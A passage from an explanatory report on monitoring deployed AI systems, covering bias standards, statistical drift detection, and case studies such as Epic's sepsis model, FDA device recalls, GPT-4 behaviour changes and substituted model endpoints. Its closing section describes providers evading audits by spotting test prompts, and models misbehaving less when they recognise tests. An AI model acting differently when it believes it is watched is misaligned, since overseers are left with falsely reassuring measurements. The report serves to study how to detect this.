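TS 12791 comes closer to such a rule. ISO/IEC published it in October 2024 as a Technical Specification, so unlike TR 24027 it can set requirements. It takes its metrics from TR 24027. The final draft requires an organisation to define acceptance criteria before it evaluates a system, and to make any criteria for outputs quantitative. The organisation must also document how it will ensure that its measures against bias keep working, follow that approach, and specify when it will repeat all its verification.

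The lender might set a rule to repeat its bias tests after every retraining, whenever it enters a new market, and whenever group B's approval rate over the last 300 applications differs from its rate at release by more than 8 percentage points. An assessor could check whether the lender wrote this rule down and followed it.

However, ISO/IEC say only that an organisation "should" consider monitoring bias during operation. A lender could presumably retest only after retraining, then leave the same model running for three years while its applicants changed. ISO/IEC do recommend watching for such changes, including drift, new uses of the system and shifts in social norms. They set no limit on the gap between groups, so one lender could allow 2 points and another 20.

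TS 12791 covers systems that classify people or predict numbers. Its final draft has one sentence on generative AI, which suggests testing with benchmarks and with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. A bank could rerun both tests on its chatbot after each update.

The European standards bodies have adopted TS 12791, but it isn't a harmonised standard. They are drafting one specifically on bias, prEN 18283. The German standards body's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (DIN, 2026), lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft's scope covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithm design. It mentions assessment and treatment but not monitoring after release, so the draft's value for repeated measurement will depend on its detailed requirements.

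The first edition may also keep flaws that reviewers point out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote if it passes its public enquiry. When a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that technical committees can settle the matter. They argue that bias depends heavily on context, so a standard may be too vague to help or too rigid to fit different systems and values. They also question whether these committees have the legitimacy to decide what the EU's legislators left open. This is a good objection to a universal limit on the gap between groups, but a much weaker one to a requirement to remeasure that gap every quarter, because a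 committee could set that requirement without deciding what counts as fair.

For hospitals, ISO/IEC are working on TS 26312. They started a ballot on the project in December 2025 and began work in March 2026 with ISO's health informatics committee. ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare* now lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. The specification addresses organisations that buy and use AI systems, and its scope includes monitoring. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the developer's tests, so the hospital is often the only organisation that can measure bias among them.

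The scope excludes bias in the people who use the system, including their tendency to trust its advice too readily. Suppose a model recommends referring 30% of patients in each of two groups to a specialist, and doctors follow the recommendation 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. If they refer nobody else, 27% of the first group and 21% of the second will see a specialist, but a hospital that monitors only the model's recommendations will not detect the difference.

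## How is drift detected, especially when correct answers come late?

Banks have to wait to learn which borrowers default, so in the meantime they test whether current applicants still resemble those in the data used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). This gives an early warning but doesn't measure accuracy, because a change in applicants doesn't always make the model less accurate, and accuracy can also fall without one.

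### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be what the lender knows about an applicant and *y* whether that person defaults.

- *Data drift* is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of inputs. For example, the lender advertises to students, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. If applicants with a given record are exactly as risky as before, statisticians call this *covariate shift*.
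- *Label shift* is a change in P(*y*), the overall default rate, while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. For example, defaulters go from 4% of borrowers to 8%, but their incomes and debts are typical of earlier defaulters.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(*y*|*x*), the chance that an applicant with a given record defaults. For example, interest rates double, and people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers now struggle to repay.

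Label shift also changes the risk attached to a given record. Suppose half of defaulters and 10% of repayers have missed a payment before. When 4% of borrowers default, someone with a missed payment has a 17% chance of defaulting. When 8% default, the chance is 30%. A model that still predicts 17% needs recalibration, although it may rank applicants as well as before.

Real changes rarely fit just one type. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common while mutations change its symptoms. They think an alarm should depend on whether a change harms the model's performance, not on what type of change it is.

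Many changes in inputs do no harm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran drift tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a supposedly random split into training and test images. The tests detected drift between the two sets, but the researchers' check for harm found none. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

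Concept drift may not change the inputs. If interest rates double and the same kinds of people keep applying, P(*x*) stays the same. A test that uses only *x* is then no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. du Pisanie and colleagues warn that a model for collecting overdue debts can look stable while inflation makes it harder for customers to pay.

Sometimes the meaning of an input changes. In another example, a model classifies anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs an enquiry on everybody, so people who had two now have three. Their risk hasn't changed, but the model now overestimates it.

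### Comparing old data with new

Banks most often use the *Population Stability Index* (PSI). The lender sorts a feature such as income into bins, then compares each bin's share *p* of the reference data with its share *q* of the live data:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Every term is positive or zero, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. Suppose the lender chose its income bands so that each held a quarter of the original applicants:

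| Income band | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

Rules of thumb differ on how alarming 0.23 is. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change. In banking, the usual thresholds are 0.10 for further investigation and 0.25 for possibly rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the banking thresholds to an example Lewis published in 1994 and call them arbitrary.

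None of these marks takes account of the sample size, although random variation alone produces a positive PSI. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, give the expected value when nothing has changed, which they credit to Yurdakul and Naranjo. For *B* bins, *N* reference records and *M* live ones, it is approximately:

expected PSI = (*B* − 1) × (1/*N* + 1/*M*)

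With no drift, ten bins and 100 records on each side, the expected PSI is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Under the usual chi-square approximation, PSI would then exceed 0.20 about 35% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. With 10,000 records on each side, the expected PSI falls to 0.0018.

Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations for each of several settings, treating the reference shares as known exactly. With ten bins, 50 borrowers and no drift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations. They then simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.10. The measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of simulations with 50 borrowers, but in only 0.03% of those with 500. They count the result with 500 borrowers as a failure to detect drift. That's debatable, since 0.10 is well below 0.25, but a sensible rule shouldn't be so much less likely to flag the same shift just because the bank has more data.

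One solution is to adjust the threshold for sample size. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, set it at (1/*N* + 1/*M*) times a critical value from the chi-square distribution. For ten bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 0.34 with 100 records on each side and 0.0034 with 10,000. The second threshold is so low that a bank with a large portfolio would get alarms about trivial changes. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank chooses, such as 5 percentage points.

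The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS) compares the old and new data without bins. For each possible income, the lender calculates the share of applicants in each dataset who earn that much or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, 70% of live applicants earn no more than the original median, compared with 50% before, so the gap is at least 20 points. With 100 applicants on each side, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 19 points, and with 10,000 on each side, if it exceeds about 1.9 points.

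PSI and KS usually check one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose applicants with high incomes used to have the largest debts, and now those with low incomes do. The distributions of income and debt could each stay the same, even though the new applicants are much riskier.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together:

1. Give each pair of applicants a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is exp(−*d*²/σ), where *d* is the distance between their records and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
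2. Average the similarity over pairs of old applicants, pairs of new applicants, and mixed pairs. Suppose the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55.
3. Add the first two and subtract twice the third: 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. Without drift, the result should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

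The lender can also train a *domain classifier* to tell old records from new ones, using half the data for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it is right for 280 of 500 held-out records, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 0.4%. The records it most confidently labels as new often reveal what has changed.

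### Which comparison detects drift soonest?

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created drift through changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one category, then counted how often each method detected it. Where a method ran several KS tests, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests, a step known as the *Bonferroni correction*.

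| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method in tests by Rabanser and colleagues needs only the model's own outputs, which most companies already store. Its success rate depended heavily on the kind of drift. When the researchers removed images of one digit or object, it detected the change 7% of the time with a sample of 100 images and 70% with a sample of 10,000.

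This study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered image classifiers, used artificial changes and ran each test once on a fixed sample. A live system receives a continuous stream of data, often text, and its operators want to keep checking for drift.

### Watching the errors themselves

When correct answers arrive reasonably quickly, the lender can monitor the error rate directly. Two older methods, DDM and ADWIN, are still common in software for data streams.

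The Drift Detection Method (DDM) assumes that, without drift, a model's error rate falls or stays level as results accumulate. After *i* predictions with an error rate of *p*, it calculates the standard error *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*) and records the values *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ from the point where *p* + *s* was lowest. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ and an alarm when it reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ.

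Suppose the lender counts each default among its approved loans as an error. *p* + *s* is lowest after 1,000 loans, when the error rate *p* is 5% and its standard error *s* is 0.69 points, so the alarm level is 7.1%. If 50 of the next 500 borrowers default, the overall error rate rises to 6.7% and *p* + *s* reaches 7.3%, which triggers the alarm. DDM reacts slowly after a long period with few errors, because the old results dilute the new ones.

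*Adaptive windowing* (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point that splits it into older and newer parts whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

Both methods need outcomes. The lender would be looking at loans it made a year ago, so by the time it got an alarm, the problem might have passed or become much worse. It could use a missed first payment as an earlier signal, but some people who miss one payment catch up.

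### Constant checking and false alarms

A lender that tests 100 independent features every day at the 5% level can expect five false alarms a day, and only 0.6% of days would have none. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each feature to 0.05%, which would reduce the share of days with at least one false alarm to about 5%, or 18 days a year. Real features are often related, so the alarms would tend to come in clusters.

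Staff who investigate several false alarms a week will probably start ignoring them. On eBay's A/B testing platform, which checks whether users are spread evenly across groups, Nie and colleagues found that a standard chi-square test raised alarms for 31 of 306 healthy experiments, while their PSI test raised none. Much of the difference probably comes from the PSI test's higher threshold. Its formula treats the planned even split as a random sample, which in this version doubles the threshold.

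Checking one number repeatedly causes a similar problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate if the lender chooses the sample size beforehand and runs the test once. If the lender instead tests after every new loan and stops at the first significant result, each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard confidence bound kept to its 10% error rate when checked once but soon exceeded it when checked continuously.

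Their solution is a bound that holds at every point in time simultaneously. The lender would use it as follows:

1. Choose a measure of error between 0 and 1 and the largest acceptable increase, say 2 percentage points.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate before release, using held-out data. Suppose this is 6%.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since release.
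4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 6% + 2% = 8%.

If the true error rate never rises by more than 2 points, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, however often the lender checks. The method is also designed not to raise alarms for harmless drift. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, shifted them or drew zigzags over them. Only the shift consistently harmed the model, although it looks the mildest to a person.

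A bet can show why unlimited checking is possible. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default. The lender starts with an imaginary €1, multiplies it by 3.4 after each default and by 0.9 after each repaid loan. If the prediction is right, the bet is fair:

0.04 × 3.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 1

The chance that a fair bet of this kind ever turns €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20. So the lender can check after every loan and raise an alarm at €20, and the risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the default rate is really 10%, the money grows by about 2.8% per loan and reaches €20 after roughly 110 loans.

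This simple bet is slow to detect a rise in defaults that comes late. After 1,000 loans with a 4% default rate, almost nothing is left of the €1, and it would then take about 2,000 loans at 10% to reach €20. The lender can avoid this by starting a new €1 bet with every loan and adding up the winnings, but the guarantee is weaker. If the alarm level for the total is €1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 loans, but a false alarm will probably come eventually. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another way to detect a change partway through a stream, with a shorter expected delay when the change does more harm.

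### Drift in text and embeddings

The chatbot's conversations have no numeric column, such as income, to sort into bins. Developers often convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then look for changes in those numbers. Text can change in many ways, and a monitor that checks for only one may miss the others, but checking for all of them takes more data to detect any change.

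*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to estimate what has changed, and bets that the new text will show the same change. It then compares the new text's score with the average score for a set of old texts. Because it places each bet before the text arrives, it can revise its estimate any number of times without making false alarms more likely. This guarantee is exact only as the set of old texts grows very large, but 30 were enough in the experiments.

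Among the versions tested, one monitor looks for changes in the texts' embeddings, and another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions detected this fastest, after it learned to include a question about whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor designed to look for ambiance was surprisingly slow. Its definition of ambiance was based on short texts written for the purpose, which turned out to be a poor guide to where the change would appear in the embeddings.

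Another test used a real system at the University of California, San Francisco, that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. It covered notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. This time, the versions that used embeddings were faster than those that used questions alone, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes.

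The questions still helped explain the change. Doctors had become less likely to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. The monitor had therefore correctly detected drift, but the drift was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model may pick out something that only accompanies the real cause.

This is good evidence that learning what to look for speeds up detection in text and images, but it comes from the method's own developers, who used three datasets and introduced large changes. A bank would want to know how well the method detects smaller changes, such as a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of wrong answers about fees.

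### Estimating performance with few or no answers

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI grader's average with a small sample of human grades, also works for monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines it with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. At each step, the monitor received one case with a known correct answer and 15 without.

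| Experiment | Error rate passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The extra data shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. A monitor that used no correct answers never raised an alarm about the images. On the language task, alarms came at about step 509 with the weakest AI grader and step 450 with the best. By default, the experiments allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter setting would make these delays longer.

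The lender can't use this method for recent loans because their outcomes aren't known yet, so it has to estimate the model's performance without them. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes three established ways to do this, which use the model's confidence, the agreement between several models, or statistics about the inputs.

The confidence approach is the simplest. Suppose the lender has 800 borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2% and 200 with a predicted rate of 10%. It should expect 16 + 20 = 36 defaults. If the mix changes to 600 and 400 borrowers, it should expect 12 + 40 = 52. The forecast is useful if the change is covariate shift, because the 2% and 10% rates are still right. But if a recession doubles everyone's risk, 104 people will default and the forecast will still be 52.

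Comparing models has a similar limit. If several models fit the old data equally well but disagree about new applicants, at least one must be wrong about those applicants. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses such disagreement to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, which ordinary drift detectors often confuse. It proves that its method works under certain assumptions about how the data changes. If a recession made all the models wrong in the same way, they would still agree, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

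*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring* is designed for gradual drift. Starting from the original cases with known outcomes, it matches each batch of data to the next and uses this chain of matches to estimate current performance. It also estimates its own uncertainty, so the lender can pay for correct answers where they help most. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead tracks how much each input contributes to the predictions. This should reduce irrelevant alarms, since an input the model doesn't use contributes nothing even if it drifts.

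Any method that makes estimates without outcomes has to rely on assumptions. A lender could see the same applicants and the same model scores whether 5% or 10% of those applicants will default. A method without outcomes would give the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Zhang and colleagues note that label-free methods with guarantees depend on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. The lender should therefore treat these estimates as forecasts and compare them with the real default rates when those arrive.

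### What to do after an alarm

The lender should first check its data feeds. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that a measure such as PSI can't distinguish a real change in applicants from a change in how the lender measures them. If recorded incomes suddenly fall by a factor of 12, a feed has probably switched from annual to monthly figures.

If the data are correct, the next step is to check whether the change does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting correct answers for the cases that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new, and testing the model on those. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled cases than using the full sample. The bank could do this with unusual chatbot conversations the same afternoon. For loans, it could ask experienced officers to review the unusual applications, though their opinions are a poor substitute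 for repayment data.

Several things may have changed at once, and not all of them are worth fixing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates how much of the model's performance fixing each one would recover. For example, if correcting a faulty address field would recover 0.1 points of accuracy and correcting the income feed would recover 4 points, the team should start with the income feed.

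Retraining in response to an alarm can make matters worse. If the lender retrains on the faulty income data, the new model will treat €3,000 as a normal annual income. Once somebody repairs the feed, the model will score nearly every applicant as if they had an unusually high income.

Recent loans can also bias the new model. A common definition of default, which du Pisanie and colleagues use, is three missed payments within 12 months. A two-month-old loan can't have met that definition, so counting it as a success makes borrowers look safer than they are. If the true default rate is 6% and half the loans in the training data are too new to have defaulted, the measured rate will be 3%. Waiting 12 months avoids this error, but by then the drift may have reversed, and a model trained on loans from a short crisis may reject good applicants for years afterwards.

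Even with good data, retraining can change scores for no useful reason. Chen and colleagues at the job site Indeed note that identical neural networks trained on the same data can give different results. Before replacing a model, Indeed compares the old and new models' scores on requests from the previous 14 days. It repeats this 30 times, with 100,000 pairs of jobs and job seekers each time. This detects unexpected changes in the scores but doesn't show which model is more accurate, so a lender should also test both on old loans with known outcomes.

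A smaller fix is often safer. Recalibration may be enough after label shift. If the model is unreliable only for a new group, such as students, loan officers can decide those cases until there are enough outcomes to learn from. If the alarm followed an update, the bank can return to the previous version.

After retraining, the lender also needs new reference data for its drift tests. But if it replaces the reference every month, it may miss slow drift. Suppose the shares in the four income bands moved from 25% each to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in ten equal monthly steps. PSI would stay below 0.003 in every comparison with the previous month, even though it would reach 0.23 against the original data. The lender should therefore also keep the data from release and compare new data with both references.

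## What has been found when deployed systems were checked?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. To catch it early, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a high score can alert staff. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Those hospitals have to rely on the vendor's claims about how well the tools work.

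### The first sepsis model

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Their main measure was the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 0.5 if scores were random. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet indicated 0.76 to 0.83.

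The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of those 843 patients promptly. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The researchers also ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. If a model flags 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, but 30 of those alerts come after the doctor has started treatment, it has detected 60% of cases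 but given useful warning in only 30%.

A related worry is that the model learned from doctors' behaviour. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and drugs, the orders appear in the patient's record and the score goes up. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspected that the data behind the score partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions. In the university's summary, AI predictions didn't seem to get more out of patient data than clinicians do.

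Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version, so at worst it ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

### What Epic changed

Epic replaced the model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company says it started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released the new version in August 2022. (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the release to November.) On that timeline, the study can't have prompted the overhaul, but the new version does address several of its criticisms. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, replaced the old formula with an ensemble of decision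 trees, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new one did better at every site. For this table, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

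| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the same software would have caught far fewer cases. False alarms also remain common, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

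These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Also, a patient counts as a case only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and it would then be counted as correct. The researchers think this effect was limited, since sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and the old model had already been sending alerts. They didn't measure whether the new model saved lives.

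According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Do 91% of models get worse?

Sepsis is a single case, and people who want a general figure often cite *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets and observed "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the 128 combinations. NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, applied that figure to machine learning in general in the title of a 2023 blog post, *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*.

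The experiment imitated deployment using old data:

1. Pick a random date and train a model on the preceding year.
2. Measure its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.
3. Pick a random number of days and measure the error again on data from that much later.
4. Divide the later error by the first. A ratio of 1 means no change.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and plot the ratio against the model's age.

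Vela and colleagues don't state how far the ratio had to rise to count as degradation. They use a limit of 2 when they estimate how long models stay accurate, but they don't apply it to the 91% figure. A model whose error grew by a few per cent over three years may therefore count the same as one whose error quintupled.

The choice of data is a bigger problem. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered flight delays at US airports, 11 share prices, four patient delays at hospital clinics, and two the weather in Basel. Nobody selected them to represent the models that companies use, and they aren't independent, because a bad winter for air travel affects many airports at once. The simulated models were also never updated. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the 91% figure doesn't estimate the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade.

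On the same weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply. A lender therefore can't infer how fast its model will lose accuracy from how fast its applicants are changing. Some errors also rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even where the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A lender that compares only July with January may retrain a model that would have recovered by itself in spring.

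### Medical devices after approval

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied only four systems, all in one large healthcare organisation, but they were in real use, which makes the results more relevant than those of simulations. None of the four kept its validation performance stable after deployment. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before other changes became detectable. A hospital that monitored only how well a model ranked its patients could miss this drift.

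Regulators' records cover far more devices but contain less detail about each. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised more than 878 AI devices in its middle risk class between 1997 and March 2024, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical performance studies for only half of the devices it reviewed. For a quarter, the manufacturer stated that it had done none. Only 2% of the studies involved randomised trials, and fewer than a third reported results by sex.

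Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used recall records to examine whether untested devices fail more often and whether it mattered if the manufacturer was publicly traded. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical studies was one of the strongest predictors of a recall. That fits the idea that testing prevents failures, but careful manufacturers may both run more studies and build better devices.

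The same cohort study found that manufacturers had formally withdrawn few devices from the market. This is weak evidence of safety, because a recall begins with somebody noticing a fault. If a device that used to find 90 of every 100 tumours now finds 80, no single missed tumour looks like a malfunction. To detect the decline, the hospital would have to follow up patients whom the device had cleared, and few recorded recalls start that way.

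### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Users of a language model can test it repeatedly without the provider's help. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the fall to GPT-4 having become less likely to reason step by step when asked.

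Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that there was no evidence of lost capability. They said behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, and slightly different prompts would bring the capability back. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the score fell sharply. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, the degradation disappeared.

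The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the paper, which covers seven tasks instead of the original four. They don't quite fit either explanation. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, and the June version appears to have done this. But the March version could hardly have scored 84% by always answering "prime", so the model may have lost some real ability on this prompt, even if another prompt would have restored it.

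The dispute over code was similar. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original AI Snake Oil post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the newer GPT-4 added non-code text to its answers. A program that ran the whole answer would crash, even if the code in it was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about capability, and the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do. But a change in behaviour can still break a product built on the model. If a bank's software can process only bare code, the product stops working the day the model starts adding introductory text. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, made the point in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, and when it changes without their knowledge, applications that depend on it start to malfunction.

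Two snapshots three months apart can't show when the change happened or whether it was gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. A daily series lets a tester match a sudden change to a particular update and see how much scores vary when the system hasn't changed.

### Do all providers serve the same model?

Many companies sell access to the same language model, each through its own *endpoint*, the address where software sends requests. A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family (8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, say), a model from a different family, and a modified version of the advertised model. Providers may also *quantise* a model, storing its numbers less precisely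 so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Gao and colleagues devised a test that sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, a method also used to detect drift, with a similarity measure that compares two texts position by position. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, according to *AgentProv* (2026). If all 31 endpoints matched the trusted copies, a 5% false alarm rate would produce one or two flags, so chance is unlikely to explain 11.

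A flag doesn't prove fraud or even worse answers. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a similar test for resellers and tried it on 16 models. An endpoint serving the right model could still fail if its settings had been changed. Such a failure is useful for customers to know about because different settings can change the answers, but the remedy is to fix the settings rather than accuse the reseller.

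Miao's method can also estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. An ordinary benchmark is bad at this. If the right model answers 80% of questions correctly, the substitute answers 60%, and the reseller diverts a fifth of requests, accuracy falls only to 76%. A customer would need about 1,700 questions on each endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Comparing the texts themselves can help because it can use differences in wording that are unrelated to correctness.

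### When the test is recognisable

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can also evade an audit that relies on specially constructed prompts, by spotting the pattern and sending those requests to the genuine model. Audit prompts therefore need to look like ordinary traffic.

Models can do something similar without any help from the provider, which is one reason why Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built their tests out of real conversations. The effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of a developer's tests, the measured rate is:

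0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

In real use the rate is 2%, about four times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the extra results share the same bias.

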